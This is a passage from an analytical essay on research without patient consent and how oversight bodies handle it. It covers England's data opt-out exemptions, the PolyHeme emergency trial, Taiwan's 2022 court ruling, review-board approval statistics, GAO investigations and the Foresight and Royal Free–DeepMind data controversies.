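Most waivers concern people who have expressed no view. Since 2022, England's committee has also had to decide whether the records of people who have opted out can be used.

Health and care organisations had to comply with the national opt-out by 31 July 2022, according to the government's *Approval standards and guidelines upholding objections under the national data opt-out*. Many of those that asked for exemptions ran clinical audits, which compare hospitals' results to find units where patients do worse than they should. The Health Research Authority's *Annual Report for the HRA Confidentiality Advisory Group 2022/23* (2023) records 38 exemption requests that year, mostly for work other than research.

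Tony Calland, the group's chair, had written in the Health Research Authority's *Annual Report for the HRA Confidentiality Advisory Group 2021/22* (2022) that nobody should override such a refusal without "very clear and convincing reasons". The group had no precedents, so it developed principles as it went along and invited some applicants it had rejected to reapply. The annual reports do not list these principles, but they describe weighing the patient's right to refuse against the risk to patients' safety if an audit lost data from particular groups.

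The group struck that balance in December 2022 when it considered the National Neonatal Audit Programme, which checks the care of babies in neonatal units in England and Wales (Confidentiality Advisory Group, 2022). The applicants made two main arguments. Losing even a handful of records could hide a problem, because serious complications are uncommon and each unit treats few babies who have them. The missing records would also not be a random sample, since opt-out rates in the audit's own data varied by unit, by region and by the mother's ethnicity.

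Suppose a hypothetical unit admits 200 babies in a year and ten die, a rate of 5%, when the national average is 3%. Twelve families opt out, and four of them are bereaved, perhaps because losing a baby made them trust the hospital less. The audit would then include only six deaths among 188 babies, or 3.2%. The unit ought to be inspected but would look ordinary, putting the babies admitted the following year at risk.

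The group advised the health secretary to exempt the audit, and he did, with conditions. Parents could still use the audit's own opt-out by speaking to a nurse on the unit. The group also asked for phone and email contacts so that parents could object after going home, and for an easy-read version of the notice, because the draft was too complex. The audit team and Bliss, a charity for premature and sick babies, had discussed the exemption with a focus group of 14 people, most of them parents of babies who had needed neonatal care.

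medConfidential doubts that opt-outs do this much damage. It complains that researchers keep predicting disaster and rarely publish evidence of it, and it points out that England's cancer registry has survived the opt-out its managers said would be catastrophic. This is a fair challenge to claims about big national datasets, which can lose 5% of their records and still give useful totals. It is weaker against an audit that ranks small units on rare events. The neonatal team had evidence that the losses would be uneven, though the letter does not cite a unit whose ranking would actually have changed.

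A more serious objection is that the opt-out helps justify the waiver. The group's standard conditions require applicants to respect patients' objections, and using Anna's record without asking seems tolerable partly because she could have objected. If she did object and the committee sets her objection aside, that part of the justification is gone, and the use needs a much stronger reason than it would if she had expressed no view.

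The best reply is that a general refusal does not clearly show whether someone would refuse a specific use. A woman who opted out in 2021 may have been thinking about companies, and might be glad for an audit to count her baby. The audit's own opt-out lets her decide about the audit separately, but only if she knows that her first refusal no longer applies, and she would have to find this out while her child was in intensive care.

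The NHS could tell her sooner, because it knows who has opted out. According to medConfidential, the NHS wrote to everyone with an older kind of national opt-out in 2018 to explain the change to the present system. It could now send the same people a list of the exempt programmes and how to refuse each one. Of the people who told Understanding Patient Data they had opted out, 83% use the NHS app, so messaging most of them would cost almost nothing. The National Data Guardian's panel came close to recommending this when it met the group in October 2022 and stressed that the public needs a clear explanation of where opt-outs do not apply and why.

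By June 2026, NHS England Digital's *Programmes to which the National Data Opt-Out should not be applied* had 34 entries. Most are audits and registries whose safety case resembles the neonatal one. Several, including three local studies of self-harm and the national system that monitors drug and alcohol treatment, cover the patients with the most to fear from a leak. A study of suicide attempts needs complete data because the people who avoid being counted may be the ones in most danger, but they are also the people most likely to refuse because of a specific fear.

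Some entries did not go through this balancing. The list attributes the exemptions for invoice checking and national patient surveys to "policy consideration", and most of the others to the group's advice. HSJ's *NHS surveys exempted from 1.6m patients' data sharing opt-outs* reported worries that applying the opt-outs would undermine improvements in care. That is a weaker reason for an exemption than the risk of missing a cluster of deaths. Surveys also involve contacting people, so the NHS could have asked patients who had opted out whether they minded being contacted.

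### Consultation

Largent and colleagues propose that researchers who want a waiver for a trial in ordinary care should, by default, first consult representatives of the patients who will be in it. The more a study changes patients' experience of care, the stronger the case for consultation, so the case is stronger for a trial that alters treatment than for a study of records. Researchers should consult early, while they can still change the design or drop the plan for a waiver, and should look for people who disagree with one another.

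Consultation can catch problems that a board would miss. In an American trial of follow-up care after a stroke, former patients asked that the handout not imply that usual care was inferior, because people who believed that might recover less well. A panel of people with dementia and their carers discussed an imaginary trial of staff shift lengths in care homes. They objected to anything that reduced residents' time with their preferred carers, which a board might have treated as a staffing detail. The team behind the trial of longer dialysis sessions later concluded that more consultation beforehand might have led it to change the design.

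The people consulted do not consent on anyone's behalf and cannot veto the study. Largent and colleagues accept this, and also that some researchers will consult people only to make a waiver look acceptable. A committee can guard against that by asking what the researchers changed as a result of the consultation. If they changed nothing, either the plan was already very good or the consultation was poor.

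### Emergency research

American rules make consultation compulsory where the stakes are highest. A patient with a cardiac arrest or a severe head injury cannot consent, and doctors may have only minutes to act. The ordinary waiver is little use for testing a new treatment on such patients, because it requires minimal risk. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration therefore created a separate exception, at 21 CFR 50.24. An ethics board must find all of the following, and a doctor who has no part in the trial must agree:

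1. The patients' lives are in danger, the available treatments are "unproven or unsatisfactory", and researchers need a trial to find out what works.
2. Consent is not feasible, because the patients are too ill to give it, treatment must start before anyone can reach their representatives, and researchers cannot identify in advance who will need it.
3. Taking part could benefit the patients themselves. Animal and other early studies must support this, and the risks must be reasonable given the condition and what is known about standard treatment.
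4. Researchers could not practicably run the trial without the exception.
5. The researchers have defined the period in which the treatment could work. During that period they must try to reach each patient's legal representative and ask for consent. If they cannot find one, they must try to reach a relative and ask whether he or she objects.
6. The researchers or the board will consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come.
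7. Before the trial, the researchers will publicly disclose its plans, risks and expected benefits to those communities. Afterwards they will publish the results and the demographic make-up of the patients.
8. An independent committee will monitor the data as they come in.

The researchers must also tell the patient, or a representative or relative, about the trial as soon as they can, and explain that the patient may leave it without penalty.

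The exception permits much greater risks than the ordinary waiver, so it has stricter conditions. Patients must stand to benefit, which isn't required in a records study, and researchers must provide notice, consultation and a chance to refuse as soon as each is possible. Consultation is harder here than in Largent's dialysis example because a dialysis clinic knows its patients, while researchers can't know who in a city will be in a car crash next year. They hold public meetings, run surveys and talk to community groups, but mostly reach people who will never be in the trial.

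### The PolyHeme trial

PolyHeme was a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories, an Illinois company, made from human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Ambulances could carry it because it did not need matching to the patient's blood type. At the time, American ambulance crews could usually give people who were bleeding to death only salt solution, which restores fluid but carries no oxygen.

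Between 2004 and 2006, Northfield ran a trial under the emergency exception at 29 American trauma centres. Crews gave injured patients with dangerously low blood pressure either PolyHeme or salt solution, chosen at random. In hospital, the control group received donated blood if they needed it. The PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme, up to six units in the first 12 hours after the injury, before doctors turned to blood. Residents of the areas involved could refuse in advance by wearing a bracelet.

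Almost nobody objected to the ambulance stage of the trial, where the alternative was saline, but the hospital stage was disputed. In 2006 the bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued in an open letter to the ethics boards reviewing the trial that the exception to consent no longer applied once a patient reached the hospital, because hospitals had blood, a satisfactory treatment for severe bleeding. They saw the trial as withholding a proven treatment from unconscious people in order to test a replacement for it.

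Defenders of the design replied that donated blood has drawbacks too, since transfusions early in treatment may contribute to organ failure, and PolyHeme might reduce that risk by delaying them. Stopping PolyHeme on arrival at the hospital would also have made the trial much less informative, because the median journey took 26 minutes, too short for the treatment to show much difference. The Food and Drug Administration and the local boards had accepted the design.

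The critics had the better argument. Blood has drawbacks and something else might do better, which is a good reason to run a trial with patients who can agree to it. But nearly every treatment has drawbacks, so this does not make blood "unsatisfactory" in the sense that justifies experimenting on people who can't agree. The scientific point about the short journey is true and explains why researchers wanted the hospital phase, but it gives the patients no reason to accept it.

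People at the public meetings also had little chance to ask about the results of an earlier PolyHeme trial in patients having aortic surgery, because Northfield had closed the trial without publishing them. The Wall Street Journal reported on it in February 2006. Ten of the 81 patients who received PolyHeme had heart attacks, compared with none of the 71 in the control group, though the company disputed that PolyHeme was to blame. The consultation therefore did not test the plan against the most worrying evidence.

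The surgeon Ernest Moore and colleagues published the trauma trial's results in 2009. Among the 714 patients, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the control group. The difference could have been due to chance, and it was smaller (11.1% compared with 9.3%) among patients whose treatment followed the protocol exactly. The Food and Drug Administration declined to approve PolyHeme that year, and Northfield went out of business.

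The hospital phase would have been just as wrong if PolyHeme had saved lives, and the bracelet could not justify it. To refuse, a person had to hear about the trial, foresee being badly hurt, and wear a bracelet every day for as long as the trial lasted. Hardly anyone would do that, so ambulance crews could not tell what patients wanted from the absence of a bracelet.

### Taiwan's right to refuse

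England's opt-out is a government policy that ministers can change, and they have said they intend to. In Taiwan, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2022 that the constitution requires a right to opt out.

Taiwan's compulsory health insurance covers nearly all of its 23 million people, and researchers use a database built from the insurer's records. In 2012 a group that included human-rights campaigners asked the insurer to stop giving their records to others for purposes unrelated to insurance. The insurer refused, and the administrative courts upheld the refusal. The group then went to the Constitutional Court, which ruled on 12 August 2022.

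The court did not require consent. It upheld the provision of the Personal Data Protection Act that lets public bodies and academic institutions use health data for necessary research, provided the results or the data do not identify anyone. But it found the surrounding law inadequate in three respects. Taiwan had no independent body to supervise data protection, and the insurer was an agency of the health ministry. The insurance statute did not specify who could store, transfer and use the records, for which purposes and with what safeguards. And people had no way to stop secondary use of their records.

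On the last point, the court reasoned that a person keeps some control over information about herself even when the state has lawfully collected it without asking. Governments therefore owe patients an opt-out and cannot treat it as a courtesy when they waive consent. The court allowed exceptions, but it told the legislature to set out in law who may refuse, on what grounds and by what procedure, and when a refusal may exceptionally be overridden. England's list of exempt programmes would fit badly with that instruction, because Parliament has not defined when a refusal can be overridden.

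The court gave the authorities three years. If they missed the deadline, people could demand an end to secondary use of their insurance records even without a new law. In May 2023 the legislature amended the Act to provide for an independent Personal Data Protection Commission, and a preparatory office opened that December. The legislature passed further amendments on supervision in October 2025, two months after the deadline. The government drafted a separate statute on how the insurer manages its records and how people can refuse secondary use.

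## What the approval records show

Notice, opt-outs and consultation protect patients only if a committee holds applicants to them, and a committee that rarely refuses applications may be suspected of not doing so. In the year to March 2023, the Confidentiality Advisory Group declined to support one of 105 applications at first review, but it gave unqualified support to only four, which suggests that it wasn't simply approving whatever it received.

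### England's figures

The group had 28 members that year, all unpaid, according to the Health Research Authority's annual report. Twenty were experts in clinical work, research or information governance, and eight were lay people. Resignations had cut the working membership to 21 the year before, and most of those who left cited the demands of their careers. The authority then recruited six experts and acknowledged that this left the group short of lay members.

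The workload has been steady. The yearly totals on the Health Research Authority's *Confidentiality Advisory Group* page range from 116 final outcomes in 2022 to 141 in both 2019 and 2020, with 130 in 2025. The 2023 total of 138 is inflated because NHS England handed one national application to local health boards, which turned it into 26 separate ones. If these counted as one, the total would be 113, the lowest in the eight years listed. Besides new applications, the group and its staff dealt with 223 amendments to existing approvals and 297 annual reviews in 2022/23.

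More research applications now go through the faster precedent route. The Health Research Authority's *Number of applications receiving a final outcome from Confidentiality Advisory Group* records 30 in 2018 and 29 in 2023, about a third of all research applications in each year. In 2025 there were 51, half the total. Full meetings dealt with the other 51, down from a peak of 78 in 2020.

The precedent route no longer saves applicants much time. In 2018 the median research application took 34 days at a full meeting and 26 on the precedent route, and in 2024 the medians were 24 and 23, according to the Health Research Authority's *Median number of days taken to receive a final outcome*. In the last three months of 2025 they were 26 and 23. The remaining advantage is that fewer volunteers have to read each application, but this also means fewer people might notice a problem with it.

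The annual reports for 2021/22 and 2022/23 break down the group's advice at first review. Full support lets a project go ahead as it stands, and conditional support lets it go ahead on stated terms. Provisional support means members accept the project in principle but want answers before they give final advice. If the group defers an application, the applicant has to submit it again.

| Advice at first review | 2021/22 | 2022/23 |
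|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 7 | 4 |
| Conditionally supported | 41 | 20 |
| Provisionally supported | 70 | 73 |
| Deferred | 17 | 7 |
| Not supported | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 136 | 105 |

Over the two years, the group rejected two of 241 applications (0.8%) and deferred more than two thirds or sent them back with questions. In 2022/23, 66 of the 85 research applications received provisional support. Non-research applications did better, with half of the 20 receiving full or conditional support immediately. The authority says these applicants are more likely to have had tailored help beforehand.

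The authority listed much the same common faults in both years. Applicants had done too little to involve the public, had weak plans for informing patients, or had not made clear which data would pass between which organisations. The first two faults concern measures that partly stand in for consent, so the group's questions were often about something patients would care about. But the categories don't show how much an applicant had to change. A team that corrected a postcode field and one that dropped dates of birth from its dataset could both be listed as provisionally supported.

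The officials who make the final decisions almost never depart from the group's advice. The Health Research Authority and the health secretary made 337 decisions in 2022/23 and, according to the Health Research Authority, 258 the year before, without once substantively disagreeing with the group. No applicant or patient formally asked for a reconsideration in either year, though applicants are rarely refused and so have little to appeal against.

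Such unanimity is normal for advisory bodies of this sort. NHS Digital, which held England's national health datasets until 2023, had its own group to advise on releasing them. NHS Digital's *Data Access Advisory Group (DAAG) Closure Report* (2017) records that NHS Digital followed the advice with only "a small handful of exceptions". In its last year the group considered 359 applications and recommended 92% of them, including some it had first deferred. When it closed, 57 applications it had recommended still had unmet conditions. Conditions protect patients only if somebody independent checks that applicants have met them. On some occasions a director had signed off the conditions without a full review by members, though he told the group when he did.

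The Confidentiality Advisory Group's staff found a larger gap in their own records. In 2022/23 they checked 455 approvals whose status was unclear because no current annual review had arrived. They closed 306, most of the remaining applicants then sent in a review, and staff were still pursuing about 100 approvals at the end. Many of the closed projects had probably just finished, but until staff asked, nobody reading the public register could tell whether a team still held patients' names. Staff have since started checking monthly for missing reviews.

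### Why a 1% refusal rate settles little

The number of refusals leaves out any bad proposals that researchers dropped after talking to staff, withdrew when members asked awkward questions, or changed to meet a condition. In 2022/23 the group's staff advised on 45 potential applications that turned out to be unnecessary. Some of those projects may never have needed confidential information, and others may have been redesigned to avoid it, but the total doesn't separate the two.

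Suppose, with invented numbers, that Northtown and Southtown each have 120 proposals from researchers to use patient records without consent. In each town, 30 of the proposals have a serious flaw, such as collecting names the study doesn't need.

| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 120 | 120 |
| Proposals with a serious flaw | 30 | 30 |
| Flawed, and dropped after advice from staff | 15 | 0 |
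| Flawed, and withdrawn after members' questions | 4 | 0 |
| Flawed, and corrected to meet a condition | 9 | 0 |
| Flawed, and refused | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed, and approved unchanged | 1 | 29 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 1 in 101 | 1 in 120 |

Both committees refuse about 1% of the applications they decide, but Northtown's approves one bad project and Southtown's approves 29. Southtown's committee might also attach conditions to every approval, if it sends all its applicants the same standard letter, so neither its refusal rate nor a count of its conditions would reveal the problem.

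The same refusal rate could arise in a town where researchers are careful and only two of the 120 proposals are flawed. The committee might be unnecessary, or the researchers might be careful because they know it will read what they send. A high refusal rate would be just as ambiguous, since it could come from strict members or from guidance so poor that applicants don't know what to submit.

Four kinds of evidence would help separate these explanations. The easiest to gather is a comparison of each application as submitted with the version the committee approved. A researcher could go through a year of England's published minutes and count how often a team gave up an identifier, added an opt-out or shortened the time it would keep the data. The Cardiff genetics study would count as a mixed result, because the team rewrote its leaflet but won support with one of the group's questions still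 unanswered.

Planted applications test the committee more directly, because whoever wrote them knows their flaws. The test needs more than a few, since a committee that misses a third of serious flaws would still catch all three planted flaws about 30% of the time, but would catch all ten less than 2% of the time. Because members are volunteers and fake applications would take up their evenings, members would have to agree to the tests in advance.

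Audits can show whether approved teams did what they promised, and the 455 unclear approvals suggest that England did too little auditing for several years. The last kind of evidence, what happened to the people affected, matters most and is the hardest to collect. It includes leaks, distress and discoveries that helped patients. The group received no formal complaints in either year, although staff helped with several from third parties. But people who don't know that a team has used their records won't complain about it.

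### The planted study of 2009

*Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes an undercover test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO investigators set up fictitious companies with counterfeit documents and an invented medical device. They then sent a plan for testing the device on people to three independent ethics boards, which are companies that review research for a fee.

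Two of the boards refused to approve the study. Their members called the plan "awful" and "a piece of junk", and one said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", according to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, judged the device "probably pretty safe" and approved the study unanimously. PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing* reports that, by a congressman's figures, Coast had earlier approved all 356 study plans it reviewed in five years, all but one unanimously.

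According to Medical Device Daily, Coast replied that government agents had deceived it with false credentials and false trial data. That is a reasonable complaint about part of the test, since few ethics boards would spot a well-forged medical licence. But the other two boards reviewed the same plan and rejected the device as dangerous, so forgery doesn't explain Coast's vote. Coast later admitted that it had found vulnerabilities in its review. It agreed to stop taking on new studies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it closed within months.

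Three boards are too few to estimate how many would have failed. One failure in three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to about 90%. The test showed that a board that had approved everything could be as bad as its record suggested, but it could not show that all such boards are bad, because the investigators did not pick boards by their approval rates.

The investigators also invented an ethics board and registered it with the federal government. They then obtained approval for a research institution that relied on this board, which could have approved the bogus study. The head of the Office for Human Research Protections, the part of the US health department that oversees ethics boards, told GAO that the department did not consider whether the boards named in such applications were adequate, although the law required it to (GAO). Officials said that registration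 was not designed as a real check and that they lacked the staff to make it one. The office later added notices to its website warning people not to treat registration as a sign of competence.

### When boards disagree about the same study

Until recently, a study at 40 American hospitals usually went to 40 review boards. Researchers could compare the boards' decisions on the same study without submitting made-up applications.

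*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions within the context of a multicenter trial* (Silverman, Hull and Sugarman, 2001) compared 16 boards that had reviewed the same trial of breathing-machine settings for patients with acute lung failure. One board waived consent, so patients at its hospital could enter the trial without anyone agreeing to it. The others required consent, and five of them let researchers obtain it from relatives by telephone.

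*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) follows a much less risky project, an observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Obtaining the approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

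Some of this variation probably arises because boards interpret "minimal risk" differently. In *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) surveyed 188 board chairs, asking them to classify common procedures in research on children. Although the chairs were applying the same definition, 23% classified an allergy skin test as minimal risk, 43% as a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% as more than a minor increase. The chairs answered individually, and boards might agree more after discussing the question.

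Local knowledge could explain some differences over consent, since boards know their own patients and, as defenders of local review say, a board serving a community with bad memories of research should be slower to waive consent. But it can't explain why one clinic thought an observational study needed no review and another thought it too dangerous to permit. Defenders can also point out that reasonable people disagree about ethics, just as judges give different sentences for similar crimes, so inconsistency doesn't show which boards were wrong. But patients seldom find out that an unusually lax board has waived their consent, so they can rarely challenge the decision as a defendant can appeal an unusually harsh sentence.

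Since 2020, the United States has dealt with the inconsistency by requiring a single board to review most federally supported research that involves several institutions. This saves a great deal of staff time and treats all the patients in a study alike. But if that board wrongly waives consent, the waiver applies at every hospital, and there is no other board's decision against which to spot the mistake. England has always had this problem because it has only one Confidentiality Advisory Group. The group's members serve on a rota, so it could send a few applications a year to two separate panels and publish how often they agree.

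How often boards waive consent is harder to establish than how often they disagree. Largent and colleagues cite a review of pragmatic trials, which test treatments in ordinary medical practice. Of the trials published between 2014 and 2019, 8.8% had a waiver for at least part of the trial, and the number of trials without consent is rising. The review counted only published trials, so it can't show how many researchers asked for a waiver and didn't get one. It also can't distinguish a board that refused every weak request from one that never received any.

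### Boards that applicants pay

Coast was a business that sold reviews to the people whose research it judged. Boards of this kind now review a much larger share of research than they did in 2009. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that independent boards made up only 2% of registered American boards but reviewed 48% of the research on FDA-regulated drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. These shares come from forms that researchers submit voluntarily to one part of the FDA. The pandemic slowed university and hospital research in 2020 and 2021, but the rise had begun well before that.

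Two companies owned by private equity firms, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of the independent boards' reviewing in 2021, so together they reviewed roughly 44% of this drug research.

Most of the 11 experts whom GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed could make such boards pay less attention to harm. Three said that for-profit boards might approve a study quickly to please a client. In *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), which Senator Elizabeth Warren's office released when GAO published its report, three senators who had requested the report criticised the "private equity takeover" of the boards. Commercial boards are faster. Two in GAO's sample reported taking about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks.

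The companies can respond that their boards meet at least weekly and pay their members, so a quick decision need not be careless. A university board may spend its extra weeks improving a study's design or waiting until professors are free to meet. The companies in GAO's sample also separate reviewers from the business by barring board members from owning shares, keeping sales staff out of board meetings, and preventing investors from seeing which studies are under review.

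They can add that university boards are not neutral either. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions. Among those with a conflict of interest, a quarter had voted on studies in which they had a conflict, and 32% had not always left the room.

These answers show that a fee is not a unique source of bias, but they don't show that the separation works. Some of the experts told GAO that evidence was lacking that such practices lead to more ethical decisions. Keeping reviewers away from the sales team also doesn't remove a simpler incentive, since everyone at both companies knows that a sponsor that dislikes one company's decisions can take its next trial to the other. A university board can't lose its customers so easily, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group can't lose them at all, because research teams in England have no rival committee to try.

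Between 2010 and 2021, FDA inspectors recorded the most serious class of violation in 7% of inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of inspections overall. The gap is small, and the most common serious failings concerned minutes and written procedures, which may have little to do with whether a board protects people.

### Who checks the American boards

GAO's 2023 investigation covered more than the commercial boards. Its staff analysed federal registration and inspection data and interviewed officials, experts and 11 organisations that run boards, which were chosen for variety rather than as a representative sample. About 2,300 boards were reviewing federally funded or regulated research. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year, and the Office for Human Research Protections completed about seven inspections a year, covering fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees.

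An FDA inspection samples up to three studies, while the other office sends a team of eight to ten people who read the files of 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet. That office found that the board had broken a rule in just over half of its 29 routine inspections, while the FDA found nothing serious enough for official action in 96% of its inspections. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the first counts minor breaches and the second disregards them. But they are consistent with inspectors finding more problems when they read more files.

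Officials told GAO that they had seen no major systemic problems in recent routine inspections and that they therefore had no reason to move scarce staff to inspections. The office had about 21 staff, three or four of whom worked on compliance. GAO pointed out that the office might have found few problems because it had done so few inspections. It had completed only one routine inspection in each of the two years before the pandemic.

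The agencies choose whom to inspect partly by how many studies each board reviews, and GAO found that some of those numbers were wrong. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined total for each board, which made the organisation look eight times as busy as it was.

GAO's more basic finding was that neither agency had ever assessed whether boards protect research participants. Inspectors check whether a board followed the rules, kept minutes and had enough members present. The large commercial boards are accredited, but accreditors also concentrate on policies and paperwork and don't audit board meetings or decisions. Most of the 11 organisations collected performance data, but mainly on volume, speed and compliance. Only one surveyed research participants about their experience. The Health Research Authority's published targets for the Confidentiality Advisory Group also concern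 speed, measured by how many days a decision takes.

No one has a validated measure of how well a board protects people. A board is also only one safeguard among several, so a trial may go well because of a careful nurse rather than the board's review. GAO suggested indirect ways to assess boards, including audits of meetings by members of other boards, invented study plans with known ethical problems, and surveys of participants. Federal bodies had received similar advice since 1998.

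The health department accepted GAO's four recommendations in 2023, and a federal advisory committee, SACHRP (2023), issued advice on measuring effectiveness that October. The agencies then formed a working group and met with outside experts. GAO still lists all four recommendations as open, two of them partly addressed, based on updates through mid-2024. By then the FDA had calculated that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every American board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as the FDA's resources allow.

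## Cases in which review failed or was bypassed

A committee's figures cover only the applications it receives. When the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent 1.6 million patients' records to the AI company DeepMind in 2015, it did not apply to any committee, so the transfer is missing from all approval figures. Review failed in different ways in three other well-documented cases. A research consortium approved its own projects, an ethics committee gave warnings that the researchers were free to ignore, and a university board decided that it had nothing to review.

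### Foresight

In 2020 the NHS began collecting coded records from family doctors' practices in England, for COVID-19 purposes only. The collection covers the coded history of every patient who did not opt out at their practice. An agreement between NHS England and a consortium called COVID-IMPACT-UK let researchers use these records, linked to hospital and other data. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of Health Data Research UK, ran the consortium, and sixteen universities were legally responsible for the data.

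Under this umbrella agreement, teams sent new ideas to the consortium's own approvals board, which usually decided within about a month, and did not have to go to NHS England's advisory group. medConfidential's complaint about the arrangement, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), puts the number of projects that bypassed the advisory group at more than 100. The campaign group accepts that this was reasonable in the 2020 emergency, but the consortium was still approving its own projects five years later.

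Foresight, which began in 2023, is a generative model of medical histories. It reads the coded events in a person's record in order and predicts what comes next, which NHS England compares to auto-complete. Given high blood pressure, then a COVID-19 infection, then chest pain, it might predict a heart attack. An earlier version had run at two London hospital trusts, according to King's College London, whose researchers built the model with colleagues at University College London. For the far larger national version, the researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), list eight datasets, 57 million people and about 8 billion events, with a note that the data were available only for COVID-19 research.

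The advisory group reviewed the umbrella agreement in February 2024, after work on Foresight had started, but medConfidential found no mention of the model in the minutes of that meeting or any earlier one. The researchers announced Foresight to the press in May 2025. According to NHS England's minutes, officials told the group on 15 May 2025 that this use of data was novel and that they were still working on how to govern such projects.

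Family doctors' representatives had not known either. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. RCGP (2025) was concerned about whether anyone was using patients' data beyond its scope. NHS England paused the project in early June, and its data protection officer began a review. According to the 5 June minutes of NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), officials had already barred the consortium from starting new projects under the agreement.

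NHS England defended the project in Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). It said approved researchers had done all the work inside its Secure Data Environment, a closed system where staff check that results identify nobody before releasing them. It also said the GP Profession Advisory Group, which includes members from the two doctors' bodies, had reviewed the agreement.

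The security was real, and medConfidential itself believes that the model never left the closed system. But the doctors were complaining about the purpose, which security does not change. The claim about review is also weaker than it sounds, because the advisory group's minutes date the profession's reviews to June 2020 and July 2021, when the doctors looked at the umbrella agreement before Foresight began.

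Removing names did not make the records anonymous. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three or more children. Her children's birth dates stay in her record and together are almost certainly unique to her, so somebody who knew them could find the rest of her history.

### The eight remaining projects

On 12 June the advisory group reviewed the consortium's last eight proposals. It supported four, on cancer screening and heart disease in people with severe mental illness; care for an irregular heartbeat; stroke and dementia; and heart attacks in people with kidney disease and frailty. It did not support the other four, on dental emergencies, prescriptions for stroke survivors, the detection of aortic disease, and hospital use in the last year of life. Members thought these went beyond COVID-19 or had too broad a purpose, though two members disagreed in three of the four cases.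 None of the eight made clear which datasets the team would use, according to NHS England's minutes.

medConfidential's complaint says that the group did not support the majority. The minutes show an even split, and they suggest that at least one of the rejected projects might have qualified after revision. Half is still a poor result. medConfidential says that the consortium had already approved all eight, whereas the minutes of 5 June describe them as still under its review, so its board might have stopped some of them itself.

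Judging by these decisions, I expect the group would have asked for a narrower project than Foresight. Most members opposed the aortic project because it added COVID-19 to a wider aim, and a general predictor of the next medical event looks much the same. Foresight's defenders could have pointed to the stroke and dementia project, which also aimed to improve prediction models. Members accepted that aim on condition that the team concentrated on COVID-19, and Foresight's researchers were testing how well it predicted direct and indirect outcomes of the disease.

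The wording of the umbrella agreement made it easy to drift this far. It covered research on how other illnesses affect COVID-19 and on how COVID-19 affects other illnesses. Because the pandemic disrupted care for nearly every illness, the second purpose could stretch to almost any study of recent records. A study of missed heart appointments in 2020 fits it well. A study of heart care before and after the pandemic fits too, and a few more extensions of this kind would reach a model of everyone's future illnesses. This is purpose drift, the gradual use of a permission for purposes beyond those it was granted for, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

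### What the Foresight inquiries found

The public knows little about the official findings. In August 2025 the advisory group heard an update on Foresight in a confidential session, and NHS England's minutes do not record what officials told it. In September the regulator released only part of its correspondence with NHS England in response to a request (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the investigation report does not seem to be public.

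The fullest account of the outcome comes from the complainant, so it should be treated with some caution. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the regulator decided that NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, controlled the data, so there was no basis for the complaint against the institute. The regulator found that the project had broken NHS England's rules, but it accepted that NHS England had taken the institute's word that Foresight was COVID-19 research. If this is right, the answer to the question the doctors cared about most depended on an assurance from the people who ran the project.

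The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. According to a passage that medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions of the model before the pause, including on the full training data, and had run first tests of its predictions. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the closed system. Yet NHS England's public case study had already credited Foresight with "significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery". medConfidential reasonably asks what evidence supported such claims if nobody outside the project had seen checked results. The project is still paused.

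The government has since changed the rule itself. According to medConfidential, a new direction in 2026 allowed researchers to use the pandemic records for other purposes. The plan had gone ahead under the title "GP Data for Consented Research" despite doctors' concerns, according to a Digital Health story on MediFormatica's *joint GP IT committee* page. medConfidential regards this as a broken promise, but ministers made the change in a public document that people can read and oppose, whereas nobody outside the consortium had a chance to oppose Foresight before it began.

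### The Royal Free and DeepMind

DeepMind, a London company Google bought in 2014, was building an app called Streams with the Royal Free trust. The app would alert doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill within days. Under an agreement of September 2015, the trust sent DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, going back five years. New Scientist obtained the agreement and reported in April 2016 that the data included HIV diagnoses, overdoses and abortions. The data could also include people the trust had treated only once, years earlier, for something unrelated to their kidneys, such as a broken wrist.

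The trust did not apply to the Confidentiality Advisory Group because it treated the transfer as direct care, for which doctors may rely on implied consent. Streams detects kidney injury by comparing a new blood test with earlier ones, and any former patient might need emergency care. This could justify holding old blood tests, but it hardly covers a record of an abortion. It also applies only once doctors are using the app, and in 2015 DeepMind was still testing it. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, told the trust in 2017 that testing was the main purpose of the transfer and that patients would not reasonably have expected it.

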